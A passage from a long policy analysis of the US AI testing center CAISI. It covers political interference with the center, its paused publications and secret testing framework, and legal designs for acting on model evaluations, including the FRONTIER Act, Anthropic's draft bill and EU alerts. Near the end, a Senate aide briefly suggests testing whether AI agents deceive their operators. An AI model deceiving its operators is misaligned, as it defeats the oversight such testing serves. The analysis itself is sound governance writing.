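CAISI has faced more political intervention in 18 months than many advisory bodies face in decades, and none of its findings has automatic legal effect. The 2025 renaming was a mild intervention. NIST (2025) described the center as industry's main government contact for testing and joint research, and FedScoop judged that its primary role was largely unchanged. The word "safety" has fallen out of favor more generally. The National (2026) reported that NIST's related AI Safety Consortium became the Artificial Intelligence Consortium in May 2026 to reflect new goals, including innovation and adoption.

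The center kept working with developers. It announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on May 5, 2026, and said it had renegotiated its older ones with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Details of the new agreements then disappeared from a government website. Reuters reported in *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* that it could find no explanation.

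#### The purchasing agreement

The center's closest thing to a legal link is its March 2026 agreement with the General Services Administration (GSA) on USAi, a platform where agencies can try out AI systems before adopting them. According to NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026), the center will help develop ways to measure how well systems perform, how secure they are and whether they work in federal employees' daily tasks. It will also help develop guidelines for testing systems before agencies adopt them and tools for checking them afterwards.

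Under this agreement, the center supplies methods, and agencies can run the tests and make the decisions themselves. A developer might still care about the methods, since a test on summarizing documents could favor one company's model and a test on writing software could favor another's. But the developer would have to persuade the center to change a method that also applies to all the developer's competitors, which is harder to do quietly than changing one word about model M.

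The agreement could come to link findings to automatic consequences without much notice. If GSA set a pass mark and removed every model that scored below it, the choice of test method would start to determine which models sell.

#### The order to stop publishing

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed the order that lets the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decide which models meet a classified cyber standard. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gives the center little role in this. Agencies must consult NIST, among other offices, when they design the test, but the order doesn't name NIST among those the NSA director must consult before designating a model as "covered".

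A week later the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that administration officials had told the center to pause its public reports on models while agencies carried out the order (recounted in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*). The officials who gave the instruction included Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. The center could still test models and share results inside the government. Some officials thought the order had given others work that the center was already doing.

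The center published some research after the instruction and still issues general guidance, so the Associated Press report that ABC News was carrying by November was too broad in saying the center had stopped publishing its research altogether. In July, the center published its assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 and joint results with Britain's AI Security Institute on the cyber abilities of another Chinese model (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). NIST is taking comments until February 2027 on the center's draft advice about measuring how much AI helps people do things they otherwise couldn't.

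Both exceptions were models from Chinese competitors of American companies. In 2024, under its original name, the center had published joint tests of models from Anthropic and OpenAI, but even before June, its best-known reports since the renaming were about Chinese models such as DeepSeek's. The instruction may therefore have changed the published record on American models less than the headlines implied. Readers still can't compare the two countries' safeguards properly if the center mostly publishes the weaknesses of one side.

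#### The security case for secrecy

The government has a serious reason to keep some results private. The Journal linked the instruction to worries that people might use advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, for cyberattacks or to develop biological weapons. A report that one model is unusually good at breaking into power companies' systems would help defenders, but attackers would also learn which model to look for. A detailed account of how testers defeated the model's safeguards would be worse. Keeping the test questions secret also makes it harder for developers to train a model specifically to pass the test.

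This reasoning may also explain the Chinese exceptions. Anyone can download GLM-5.2, so withholding an assessment of the model does little to keep its abilities from attackers, and publishing one warns businesses that might otherwise install the model.

Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, accepted much of the security case but disagreed about publication. In *CAISI Letter* (Budd, 2026), he told Cairncross and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, that published findings help other researchers and steer companies away from unsafe Chinese systems. He asked them to let the center publish "to the extent possible". That wording gives officials wide discretion but rejects a general pause on publication.

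A possible compromise is to publish the conclusion and the degree of confidence in it while keeping the technical details classified. The pause did not distinguish between them, at least as the Journal described it.

#### The unpublished testing framework

The June order also called for a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government up to 30 days of access to a covered model before releasing it to other trusted partners. Officials finished the framework by the August deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), but would not say what it contained. The next day, staff went over it with companies, and Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would see the details. The order required officials to classify the cyber test, but did not require them either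 to publish the framework or to keep it secret.

The security argument is weaker for a framework, which sets out matters such as who sees a model, how officials protect a company's secrets and which partners get early access. Publishing most of that would not teach anyone to attack a hospital, but it would let outsiders see whether the rules favored some developers, and a smaller company that was not invited could learn what the government expected of it.

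Critics with very different politics objected. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute argued in *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* (2026) that the secrecy would damage both trust and innovation. The AI Now Institute, which usually wants tighter control of AI companies, published a similar complaint that only firms such as OpenAI, Meta and Nvidia would know the rules.

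Hale's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (2026) reported in September that the nonprofit Protect Democracy had sued federal agencies over the White House framework for testing AI models. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) confirmed that month that officials had still not released it. The government reached an agreement with the nonprofit but then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

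#### The informal line to the White House

White House officials became involved in running the center before the June order. According to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relayed a report by The Information, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited Kratsios and Cairncross around April to help manage it. That month the department hired a director but fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. In October the administration was planning to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross.

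A White House official explained the move on practical grounds, saying that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had made the center's distance from AI decisions a problem. According to two former government officials cited by ABC News in November, the center's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Both spoke anonymously to protect current staff, so outsiders know little about what the arrangement requires.

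Supporters think that being closer to the president could bring the small center more attention and money. Critics fear that officials will mute findings to suit the technology industry. OpenAI publicly asked for a stronger and better funded center, which doesn't fit the simplest version of that fear. But a company might want a strong tester because it expects to pass, or because it prefers one federal office to 50 state regulators.

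The informality is a bigger problem than White House involvement. Congress and the public know whom to blame for a distorted report if a president formally takes charge of the center. But when its staff quietly answer to an office other than the one that officially supervises them, each office can say the other made the decision.

No one has shown that these changes altered a test result. But the pause did affect what the center published, and officials never announced it or explained why some reports could still be published. Politics probably influenced the center's publications, though a genuine security policy carried out badly could have left a similar record.

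### Whether advisory status reduces pressure

Officials have dismissed Nutt and Brown, closed the Cyber Safety Review Board and intervened repeatedly at CAISI, all without a binding finding as a reason. Advisory bodies can therefore be politicized even when their findings have no legal effect, and a politician who attacks a body after its advice becomes binding may have been willing to attack it before.

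These cases do not refute the second premise of the argument against legal links, that people put more effort into influencing a finding when more depends on it. Much can depend on a finding that binds no one. A report that an American model helps attackers could drive away its developer's customers, embarrass a president who has praised the industry, or reveal something useful to a foreign government. Evidence that pressure stays the same when the stakes change would undermine the premise, but dramatic stories about bodies whose findings have no legal effect can't provide it. These stories also leave out the many advisory panels that nobody attacks.

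The NTSB offers modest support for the premise that giving findings legal effect exposes an advisory body to pressure. Congress kept its reports out of damages suits partly to protect it from fights over large claims. But the NTSB also has independent status, fixed terms for its members and around 400 employees, and nobody can tell how much of its resilience comes from these protections rather than from the bar on using its reports as evidence.

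#### Could expected legal effect explain the pressure on CAISI?

Officials might have wanted control of the center because they expected its findings to carry more legal weight later, and they had reason to expect this. The purchasing agreement came about a month before the White House officials' invitation to help manage the center. In early May, news reports suggested that the administration was considering government clearance of new models before release, which would have made test results extremely valuable. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a draft bill on security testing and a House bill that would require evaluations of some models before deployment. Other bills would let the Commerce Department license private evaluators.

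It also notes that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber abilities. An official can use CAISI's results in a decision like that without a statute that mentions CAISI, so controlling the testers would be valuable even if their findings never gained automatic legal effect.

Other evidence points the opposite way. The June order expressly says that it does not authorize a licensing or clearance requirement. It also gave the NSA the decision about covered models, which probably reduced CAISI's prospects of making binding findings just before officials told it to stop publishing. Sidelining the center would have made little sense if they had wanted to use its findings as a legal weapon. Press reports attributed the decision to security, coordination and a dispute over which office should do the testing, and none of the officials quoted mentioned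 federal purchasing.

The expectation that findings will later gain legal effect seems to explain the fight over who tests models better than it explains the pause in publication. Designating a model as covered has mild consequences today, but whoever controls the designation would be in a strong position if Congress later made testing compulsory. Pausing public reports does not obviously help anyone secure that position, and it makes more sense as an attempt to control information that already mattered.

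The timing of the purchasing agreement is suggestive at most, because Anthropic's Mythos had alarmed officials that same spring. The documents the government has withheld from Protect Democracy might show whether officials were considering later legal uses when they designed the framework.

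## Legal designs between automatic effect and mere advice

White House officials intervened at CAISI even though its findings bound no one, so lawmakers can't protect testers just by keeping their reports advisory. But lawmakers can give a finding some legal force without making it decisive. They can decide who may block its legal effect, how heavily that effect burdens the developer, how long it lasts, and who picks the testers. Each choice weakens part of the case against giving findings legal force, but most also give people something new to fight over.

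### An official between the finding and the ban

The first premise, that a link raises what a finding is worth, is weaker when an official decides whether to act on the finding. Suppose an adverse finding costs M's developer $100 million if agencies act on it, and a purchasing official acts on 60% of such findings. The developer's stake in the testers' wording is then $60 million, instead of $100 million under an automatic rule. But once the testers publish an adverse finding, the full $100 million depends on the official's choice, so the developer has a reason to try to influence the official too.

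The earlier model of a lobbying developer gives an estimate of how much this helps. If the center's protections are worth $4 million, a developer with $100 million at stake spends $16 million and gets an accurate finding changed 80% of the time. With $60 million at stake, it spends about $11.5 million and succeeds 74% of the time, so 26 of every 100 accurate adverse findings survive instead of 20. But the official would act on only about 15 of those 26, while an automatic rule would enforce all 20. In this model, leaving the decision to an official always preserves more accurate findings but blocks fewer dangerous purchases than an automatic rule.

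That could still be a good trade. Hospitals and foreign governments can read the extra reports, and some of the official's refusals will be right, as the FAA's refusal to require child seats on planes may have been.

Two targets can be harder or easier to capture than one, depending on what the person applying the pressure wants. Suppose pressure works on the testers and on the official 30% of the time each, independently. A rival who wants a false ban on M has to win over both, which happens 9% of the time. M's developer can escape a deserved ban by winning over either, which happens 51% of the time. A legislature that worries more about dangerous models could instead bar purchases unless both the testers and the official clear the model. The developer would then have to win over both, so its chance would fall to 9%, while the rival's would rise to 51%.

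None of this arithmetic holds if one administration can replace both the testers and the official, as happened with ACIP and the CDC director. Officials also usually review only adverse findings, so if the testers wrongly clear M, there is no ban to approve or reject.

### A duty to act or explain

A legislature can require an official either to follow a finding or to publish reasons for refusing by a deadline. This mainly addresses the fourth premise, that the damage exceeds the gain, because it gives advice more influence while leaving the decision with an accountable official. The US transportation secretary must respond in this way to the National Transportation Safety Board's recommendations within 90 days. Under Britain's Climate Change Act of 2008, ministers must publish their reasons if they set a national emissions limit different from the one their expert committee recommends. They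 adopted the recommended level for each of the first six limits, though they may have agreed with the advice anyway.

The duty to explain refusals somewhat raises the developer's stake in the testers' wording. If it led the purchasing official to act on 60% of adverse findings instead of 40%, that stake would rise from $40 million to $60 million. The design fails when officials learn to write reasons that would fit any refusal, such as a statement that the department considered the finding along with other factors. Officials can also classify their reasons as secret. A court could demand better reasons, but only if the law gives someone the right to sue.

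### Dated standards, several testers and smaller penalties

A law can cite one dated edition of a standard and require legislators or an agency to readopt, replace or drop it on a schedule, perhaps every two years. Someone who persuades NIST to delete a paragraph then gains nothing until the next vote. Without the schedule, the citation could remain unchanged for decades, as OSHA's chemical limits did. The default when nobody votes is important because companies that dislike the standard only have to cause delay if it lapses, but have to win a vote if it continues.

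Scheduled expiry can also suit a finding about a single model. A finding about M could lapse after a year unless the center tested the current version, so that an old finding wouldn't apply indefinitely to an updated product. The developer would then have a reason to delay or hinder the retest, unless it needed a new result to return to the market.

Using several testing bodies makes it harder for pressure to succeed. Suppose pressure works on any one laboratory 30% of the time. If three laboratories test M independently and the majority decides, the developer gets its way about 22% of the time. If the developer may choose which report to submit, it gets its way 66% of the time, which is the problem insurers created by shopping for generous private ratings. Majority voting also helps the developer if pressure works on each laboratory more than half the time. At a 60% success rate, the developer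 gets its way 65% of the time. AI testing laboratories may also be less independent than they look, because they recruit from the same companies and may depend on the same developer for access.

Graded consequences replace one large penalty with smaller steps. Suppose a score of 50 out of 100 triggers a ban that costs the developer $100 million, and lobbying can move a score by five points. If scores are spread evenly, 5% of models are close enough to the line for lobbying to avert the ban. If the law instead imposes four steps of $25 million at different scores, 20% of models are close enough to a step, but each developer has only $25 million to save. The average stake across all models is the same. However, a center with protections worth $25 million would deter every developer facing a small step, while a developer facing the $100 million ban would still lobby and would succeed half the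 time.

Finer steps risk making small differences matter everywhere, as they did when American insurance regulators replaced six categories of bond with twenty. Penalties can also rise with a company's conduct instead of a test score. Quartz (2026) reports that in June 2026 Anthropic proposed fines based on a developer's global revenue that would increase after repeated violations. This gives testers less power over a first penalty, but it gives companies more reason to fight any finding that counts as a repeat violation.

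### Money, terms and who picks the tester

Secure funding and fixed terms are meant to help a body resist pressure without changing the legal weight of its findings. Fixed terms have offered less protection in American agencies since *Slaughter*. Funding from outside the yearly budget also offers limited protection. Congress funds the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau through the Federal Reserve so that lawmakers can't cut off its money in the yearly budget. But in February 2025 its acting director, whom the president had chosen, declined to request the next payment.

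CAISI has neither protection. A House committee advanced a bill in June 2026 to write the center into law and authorize funding for it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Even if the bill became law, Congress would still have to vote to provide the money.

Neutral assignment is meant to stop companies from hiring the most lenient evaluator. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit private AI auditors, collect fees from developers and decide which auditor examines which company. It bases part of its case on *Slaughter*, arguing that if federal agencies can no longer be counted on to be independent, Congress should have them oversee private auditors instead of relying on them for neutral technical judgments.

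The best evidence for this approach comes from an experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan published in 2013. Factories there normally chose and paid their own auditors. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less. The experiment can't show how much of these effects came from the assignment alone, because the payment and the rechecks changed at the same time.

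A clearinghouse would also be another target for pressure. A developer that couldn't pick its auditor could lobby over who gets accredited, and a president who controlled the clearinghouse could use it to influence every audit. The Federation's fee system is opt-in, so developers that disliked their auditors might stop paying. The idea has failed before because of industry preference. In 2010 the US Senate voted for a board that would assign rating agencies to complex securities, but in the final law Congress only asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to study the problem, and the commission never set one up.

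### Base closures taken or rejected whole

Congress has dealt with a similar problem over military bases. Nearly everyone agreed that the country had too many, but members of Congress fought to save their own. After a 1977 law added procedural hurdles, the Pentagon closed no major base for a decade. Under a 1990 law, the Pentagon proposed a list of closures, and a temporary independent commission could change the list where it departed substantially from published criteria. The president then had to accept or reject the whole list. If he accepted it, the closures went ahead unless Congress rejected it within 45 days.

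Congress had to accept or reject the commission's list of base closures as a whole, so a senator could save one base only by defeating all the other closures. This made pressure at the political stage less likely to succeed, and Congress never rejected a list in the four rounds under that law, in 1991, 1993, 1995 and 2005. Communities lobbied the commission instead. In 2005 it took several large bases off the Pentagon's closure list, including a submarine base in Connecticut and an Air Force base in South Dakota. The commissioners gave military and financial reasons, so the removals don't prove capture. President Clinton accepted the 1995 list but worked around it by promising to use private contractors to keep jobs at two depots due to close, in California and Texas.

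The president's decision also protected the commission from lawsuits. In *Dalton v. Specter* (1994), the Supreme Court refused to review the closure of Philadelphia's naval shipyard, partly because the commission's report had no direct legal consequences until the president acted. An AI testing center whose findings needed an official's approval could argue against judicial review on similar grounds.

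The all-or-nothing rule would be hard to copy for individual AI models. An official could accept or reject a quarterly batch of findings as a whole, but a dangerous model might cause harm before the quarter ended. A base-closure list covered many states, so rejecting it meant giving up large savings. A batch of findings might cover only three models, so an official who wanted to spare one developer could reject the whole batch and lose little. The rule would work better for an annual package of test methods and pass marks, which affect every developer.

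### A Medicare board that never met

The Affordable Care Act created the Independent Payment Advisory Board (IPAB) in 2010 to control spending in Medicare, the federal health program for older people. The board was to have 15 expert members with six-year terms. If projected spending growth per person passed a target, the board would propose cuts, and the health secretary would have to carry them out unless Congress passed a substitute that saved as much. This default made the board's advice nearly automatic. Findings under *Braidwood* also stay in force by default, but the secretary can veto them acting alone, while stopping the board's cuts required a new law.

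Before the board had any members, hospitals won an exemption from most of its cuts until 2020. Doctors' groups and drug companies campaigned for repeal, and opponents called the board an unaccountable panel that would ration care, although the law forbade it to propose rationing. No president ever nominated anyone to it. Spending growth stayed below the target, so the board never issued a finding that could have provoked this opposition. Congress abolished it in February 2018.

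This case is more informative than most stories about attacks on experts because a similar body provides a comparison. The Medicare Payment Advisory Commission has advised Congress on many of the same payments since 1997, and it often recommends lower ones than hospitals and doctors want. Its advice is not binding, and it still exists. The two bodies dealt with largely the same industry and subject, but only the board whose proposals took effect by default provoked a successful campaign to abolish it. This is good evidence for the second premise, that people fight harder when more depends on a finding.

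The comparison is imperfect because Republicans wanted to repeal the whole Affordable Care Act, including the board. But dozens of House Democrats also voted to abolish the board in 2017, so hostility to the act can't fully explain the opposition to it. Long terms for board members didn't protect the board, since its opponents could leave the seats empty.

### Three ways to act on a warning about a model

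The main proposals in Congress and the EU's AI Act require someone to decide whether a warning should lead to a restriction, rather than making the restriction automatic. The proposals are the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, and a rival draft that Anthropic circulated among lawmakers and Politico published in October. The two proposals and the AI Act each give the decision to different people.

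| Clause | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gives the warning | Private verifiers with a federal license | Private evaluators who register and certify themselves | The scientific panel of 60 experts |
| When they must give it | Within 72 hours of determining that a risk is imminent | Within 72 hours of completing the assessment | Never, since alerts are optional |
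| Who can restrict the model | The commerce secretary, on a written finding | A federal court, if the Commerce Department asks | The European Commission |
| What a court does | Reviews a final order and can overturn it if it is arbitrary or unlawful | Decides every question itself | Reviews the Commission's decision if someone sues |

The difference in the 72-hour clauses could affect how soon a danger is reported. Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier who discovered a danger in the first week of a long assessment would have to report it within 72 hours. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), which relays Politico's account, the clock in Anthropic's draft starts only when the assessment ends. A developer might then delay the report by asking for another round of tests.

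### The FRONTIER Act's verifiers and the commerce secretary

The bill, H.R. 9925, began with five cosponsors besides Obernolte (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). None of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee in the House over the summer had reached the floor by September 17 (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

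The House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) puts its strictest duties on developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. Each would have to retain an independent verification organization, a private body that judges whether the company's safety practices are adequate. At least every six months, the verifier would have to send a report to the company and the Commerce Department at the same time, which would give the company less chance to negotiate the wording before the government saw it.

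The bill's standard requires verifiers to make a value judgment as well as measurements. Safety practices are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A private firm would thus have to weigh, for example, a possible medical discovery against a possible attack, a judgment many voters would expect an elected government to make.

If a verifier decides that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the commerce secretary, but the referral itself restricts nothing. The secretary may issue a provisional order lasting up to 45 days, and then a final order lasting 90 days. The final order requires a written finding that gives facts and reasons, and renewing it requires a new finding. The developer can demand a hearing within the department, where the secretary must show that adequate evidence supports the order. The secretary can also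 act without a referral, and can restrict particular uses instead of the whole model.

This removes much of the legal value of a verifier's warning, but the bill does little to make the secretary answer for ignoring one. The secretary must notify Congress within three days of issuing an order and must publish final orders, but does not have to explain a decision not to act. State attorneys general who opt in could receive the referrals, but the public could not use the federal freedom of information law to obtain verifiers' reports held by the department. A duty to publish the number of rejected referrals, with reasons, would fix much of this problem without giving verifiers more power.

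The bill also gives the commerce secretary influence over both targets. The secretary would appoint a new under secretary for AI security, who would license the verifiers and write their conflict-of-interest rules. The bill gives that official no fixed term or protection from dismissal. The secretary could spare a favored developer by declining to issue an order, or seek expert support for restricting an unpopular one by pressuring the under secretary, who decides which verifiers keep their licenses.

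Even so, a written procedure may be better than what happened without one in June 2026, when the administration restricted Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5 models. According to American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*, the White House used export control law to order the company to cut off foreign users, and Anthropic suspended the models for everyone to avoid breaking the order. Under the FRONTIER Act, no federal official, including the president, could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk except through the bill's procedure, and a developer could sue over any other attempt. Everyone who wanted a model restricted or left alone on those grounds would then lobby the commerce secretary.

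The bill would also block new state requirements for developers on catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* names California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act among the bill's targets. Companies would avoid having to comply with several sets of rules, but states could not step in with such rules of their own if the Commerce Department were captured.

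#### How a verifier could lose its license

The bill would require the under secretary to revoke a verifier's license after finding that models it verified don't reduce catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. The verifier could keep its license only by showing that it had reported the problem and recommended adequate fixes, and that the failure happened because the developer didn't make them. Daniel King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, supports the bill partly because he thinks the threat of losing a license should encourage rigorous work.

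The listed grounds for revocation include failing to catch a danger, but they don't include raising a false alarm. A verifier worried about revocation could protect itself by listing every weakness it could imagine and recommending a fix for each. The department would then have trouble finding the serious warnings.

The commercial incentive, by contrast, favors leniency, because the developer chooses its verifier, as King notes. Suppose a verifier's license is worth $40 million in future business, and a harsh report carries a 30% chance of losing a client worth $10 million. Reporting a weakness then costs the verifier $3 million on average. If officials caught every failure, the verifier would report any weakness it thought had more than a 7.5% chance of proving to be a failure. If they caught only one failure in ten, it would report only those it thought had more than a 75% chance. The same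 clause could thus produce alarmist or lenient verifiers, depending on how often officials catch failures.

The bill allows such checks, since the under secretary can order extra assessments to reproduce a verifier's findings. It is less clear who would have the skill and money to judge the results. An earlier discussion draft would have authorized $100 million a year for CAISI, King recalls, but the FRONTIER Act gives the center no role. The bill lets the department collect fees from developers only to cover the cost of a company registry.

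Lawsuits would do little to discipline verifiers. If an approved model caused a catastrophe, victims could sue the verifier only for deaths or serious injuries, and only with clear and convincing evidence of willful misconduct. This protects verifiers from the kind of lawsuits that surrounded IARC's glyphosate finding, but it leaves loss of the license as almost the only penalty for a careless report. Officials may hesitate to revoke a license if there are only two or three qualified verifiers, because developers would have few others to hire. Under the bill, Congress's audit office would report each year on the size of the verifier market and the verifiers' independence.

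### Anthropic's draft and the court

Anthropic's draft bill gives the final decision to a judge. To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to make its own case in federal court, and the draft would bar other agencies and officials from suspending one (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators (Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*). Federal judges serve for life and companies can't lobby them in private, so judges are much harder to pressure than a cabinet secretary.

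The evaluators are the weak point. They could certify themselves and would need no license, so they would have none to lose if they missed a danger. A developer couldn't make their pay depend on the result, but Hashim quotes the lawyer Charlie Bullock's prediction that they would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available."

A court can correct a false alarm but not a false clearance that nobody brings to it. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026) that an evaluator chosen by the developer would probably be the government's only source of information inside the company. The draft therefore protects developers from a mistaken ban much better than it protects the public from a mistaken approval. According to Hashim, the draft also requires the judge to consider how blocking a model would harm the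 developer, its users and the public, but doesn't mention the harm from leaving the model available.

Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that halting a model is a substantial power and the law should guard against its abuse. His concern is easy to understand, since the White House had restricted Anthropic's models a few months earlier. He also accepted that the bar can't be so high that nobody ever uses the power, and he promised clearer wording to preserve the states' role in setting standards for evaluators. Mowshowitz would rather let the government block a model first and defend the decision quickly in court, because some AI disasters can't be undone. The FRONTIER Act's provisional orders come closer to this, although a developer would usually have to wait for the final order before challenging a provisional one in court.

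Senators of both parties were close to agreeing on another AI bill when disputes with Anthropic put it on hold, according to unnamed sources cited by Punchbowl and relayed by the news service Newsquawk. The company reportedly objected to giving the Commerce Department a continuing power to seek injunctions, though it also pushed for public disclosure of risks. If the account is right, a developer was trying to influence the decision that would follow a finding, which is where we would expect some of the pressure to go, based on the worked example.

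Anthropic's public position has since become stricter. In November, its chief executive's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed laws that would require outside audits and place evaluators inside AI companies with the same access as employees. These evaluators would miss less, but they might come to think like the companies hosting them. Amodei added that following AI legislation should not shield a company from liability, in a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). Without that shield, a developer would have less to gain from a falsely favorable audit.

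### Europe's qualified alerts

The EU's scientific panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk across the Union, or that the model belongs in the AI Act's category of models with systemic risk. The alert must describe the facts and give reasons. The Commission can then use its general powers to investigate. It can also formally place the model in the systemic-risk category, which brings extra duties such as reporting serious incidents.

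A developer that feared such duties would have some reason to lobby panel members but more reason to lobby the Commission, which can act without an alert and can ignore one. This arrangement protects the experts reasonably well. But the article on alerts does not require the Commission to tell the public why it took no action, so panel members could send a well-supported warning and outsiders might never learn of it. Requiring a public answer by a deadline, while allowing the Commission to withhold dangerous details, would make it harder to ignore an alert unnoticed.

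### Senator Cantwell's framework

In October 2026, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published six principles that would make technical standards much more binding. According to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026), NIST would set safety standards for the most advanced models and update them as risks changed. Government and outside testers would examine the models continuously, and independent auditors would confirm that developers met the standards.

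Dividing the work among several bodies could make the system harder to capture. A committee aide suggested that government specialists might test whether AI models help people make biological or nuclear weapons, while outside groups tested whether AI agents deceive their operators. But if only one body tested for each danger, a developer whose model posed a biological risk would have to persuade only the biology testers. Having more than one body test for each danger would cost more but give better protection.

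NIST would be the most valuable target, since a change to its standards could alter every developer's duties. The White House has already told it to remove topics from a voluntary framework. Cantwell's principles do not yet include legislative text, and the aide said enforcement would be worked out in negotiations. Lawmakers could still require a separate vote or a public rulemaking before new standards bind developers, and a hearing before a failed audit leads to a penalty.
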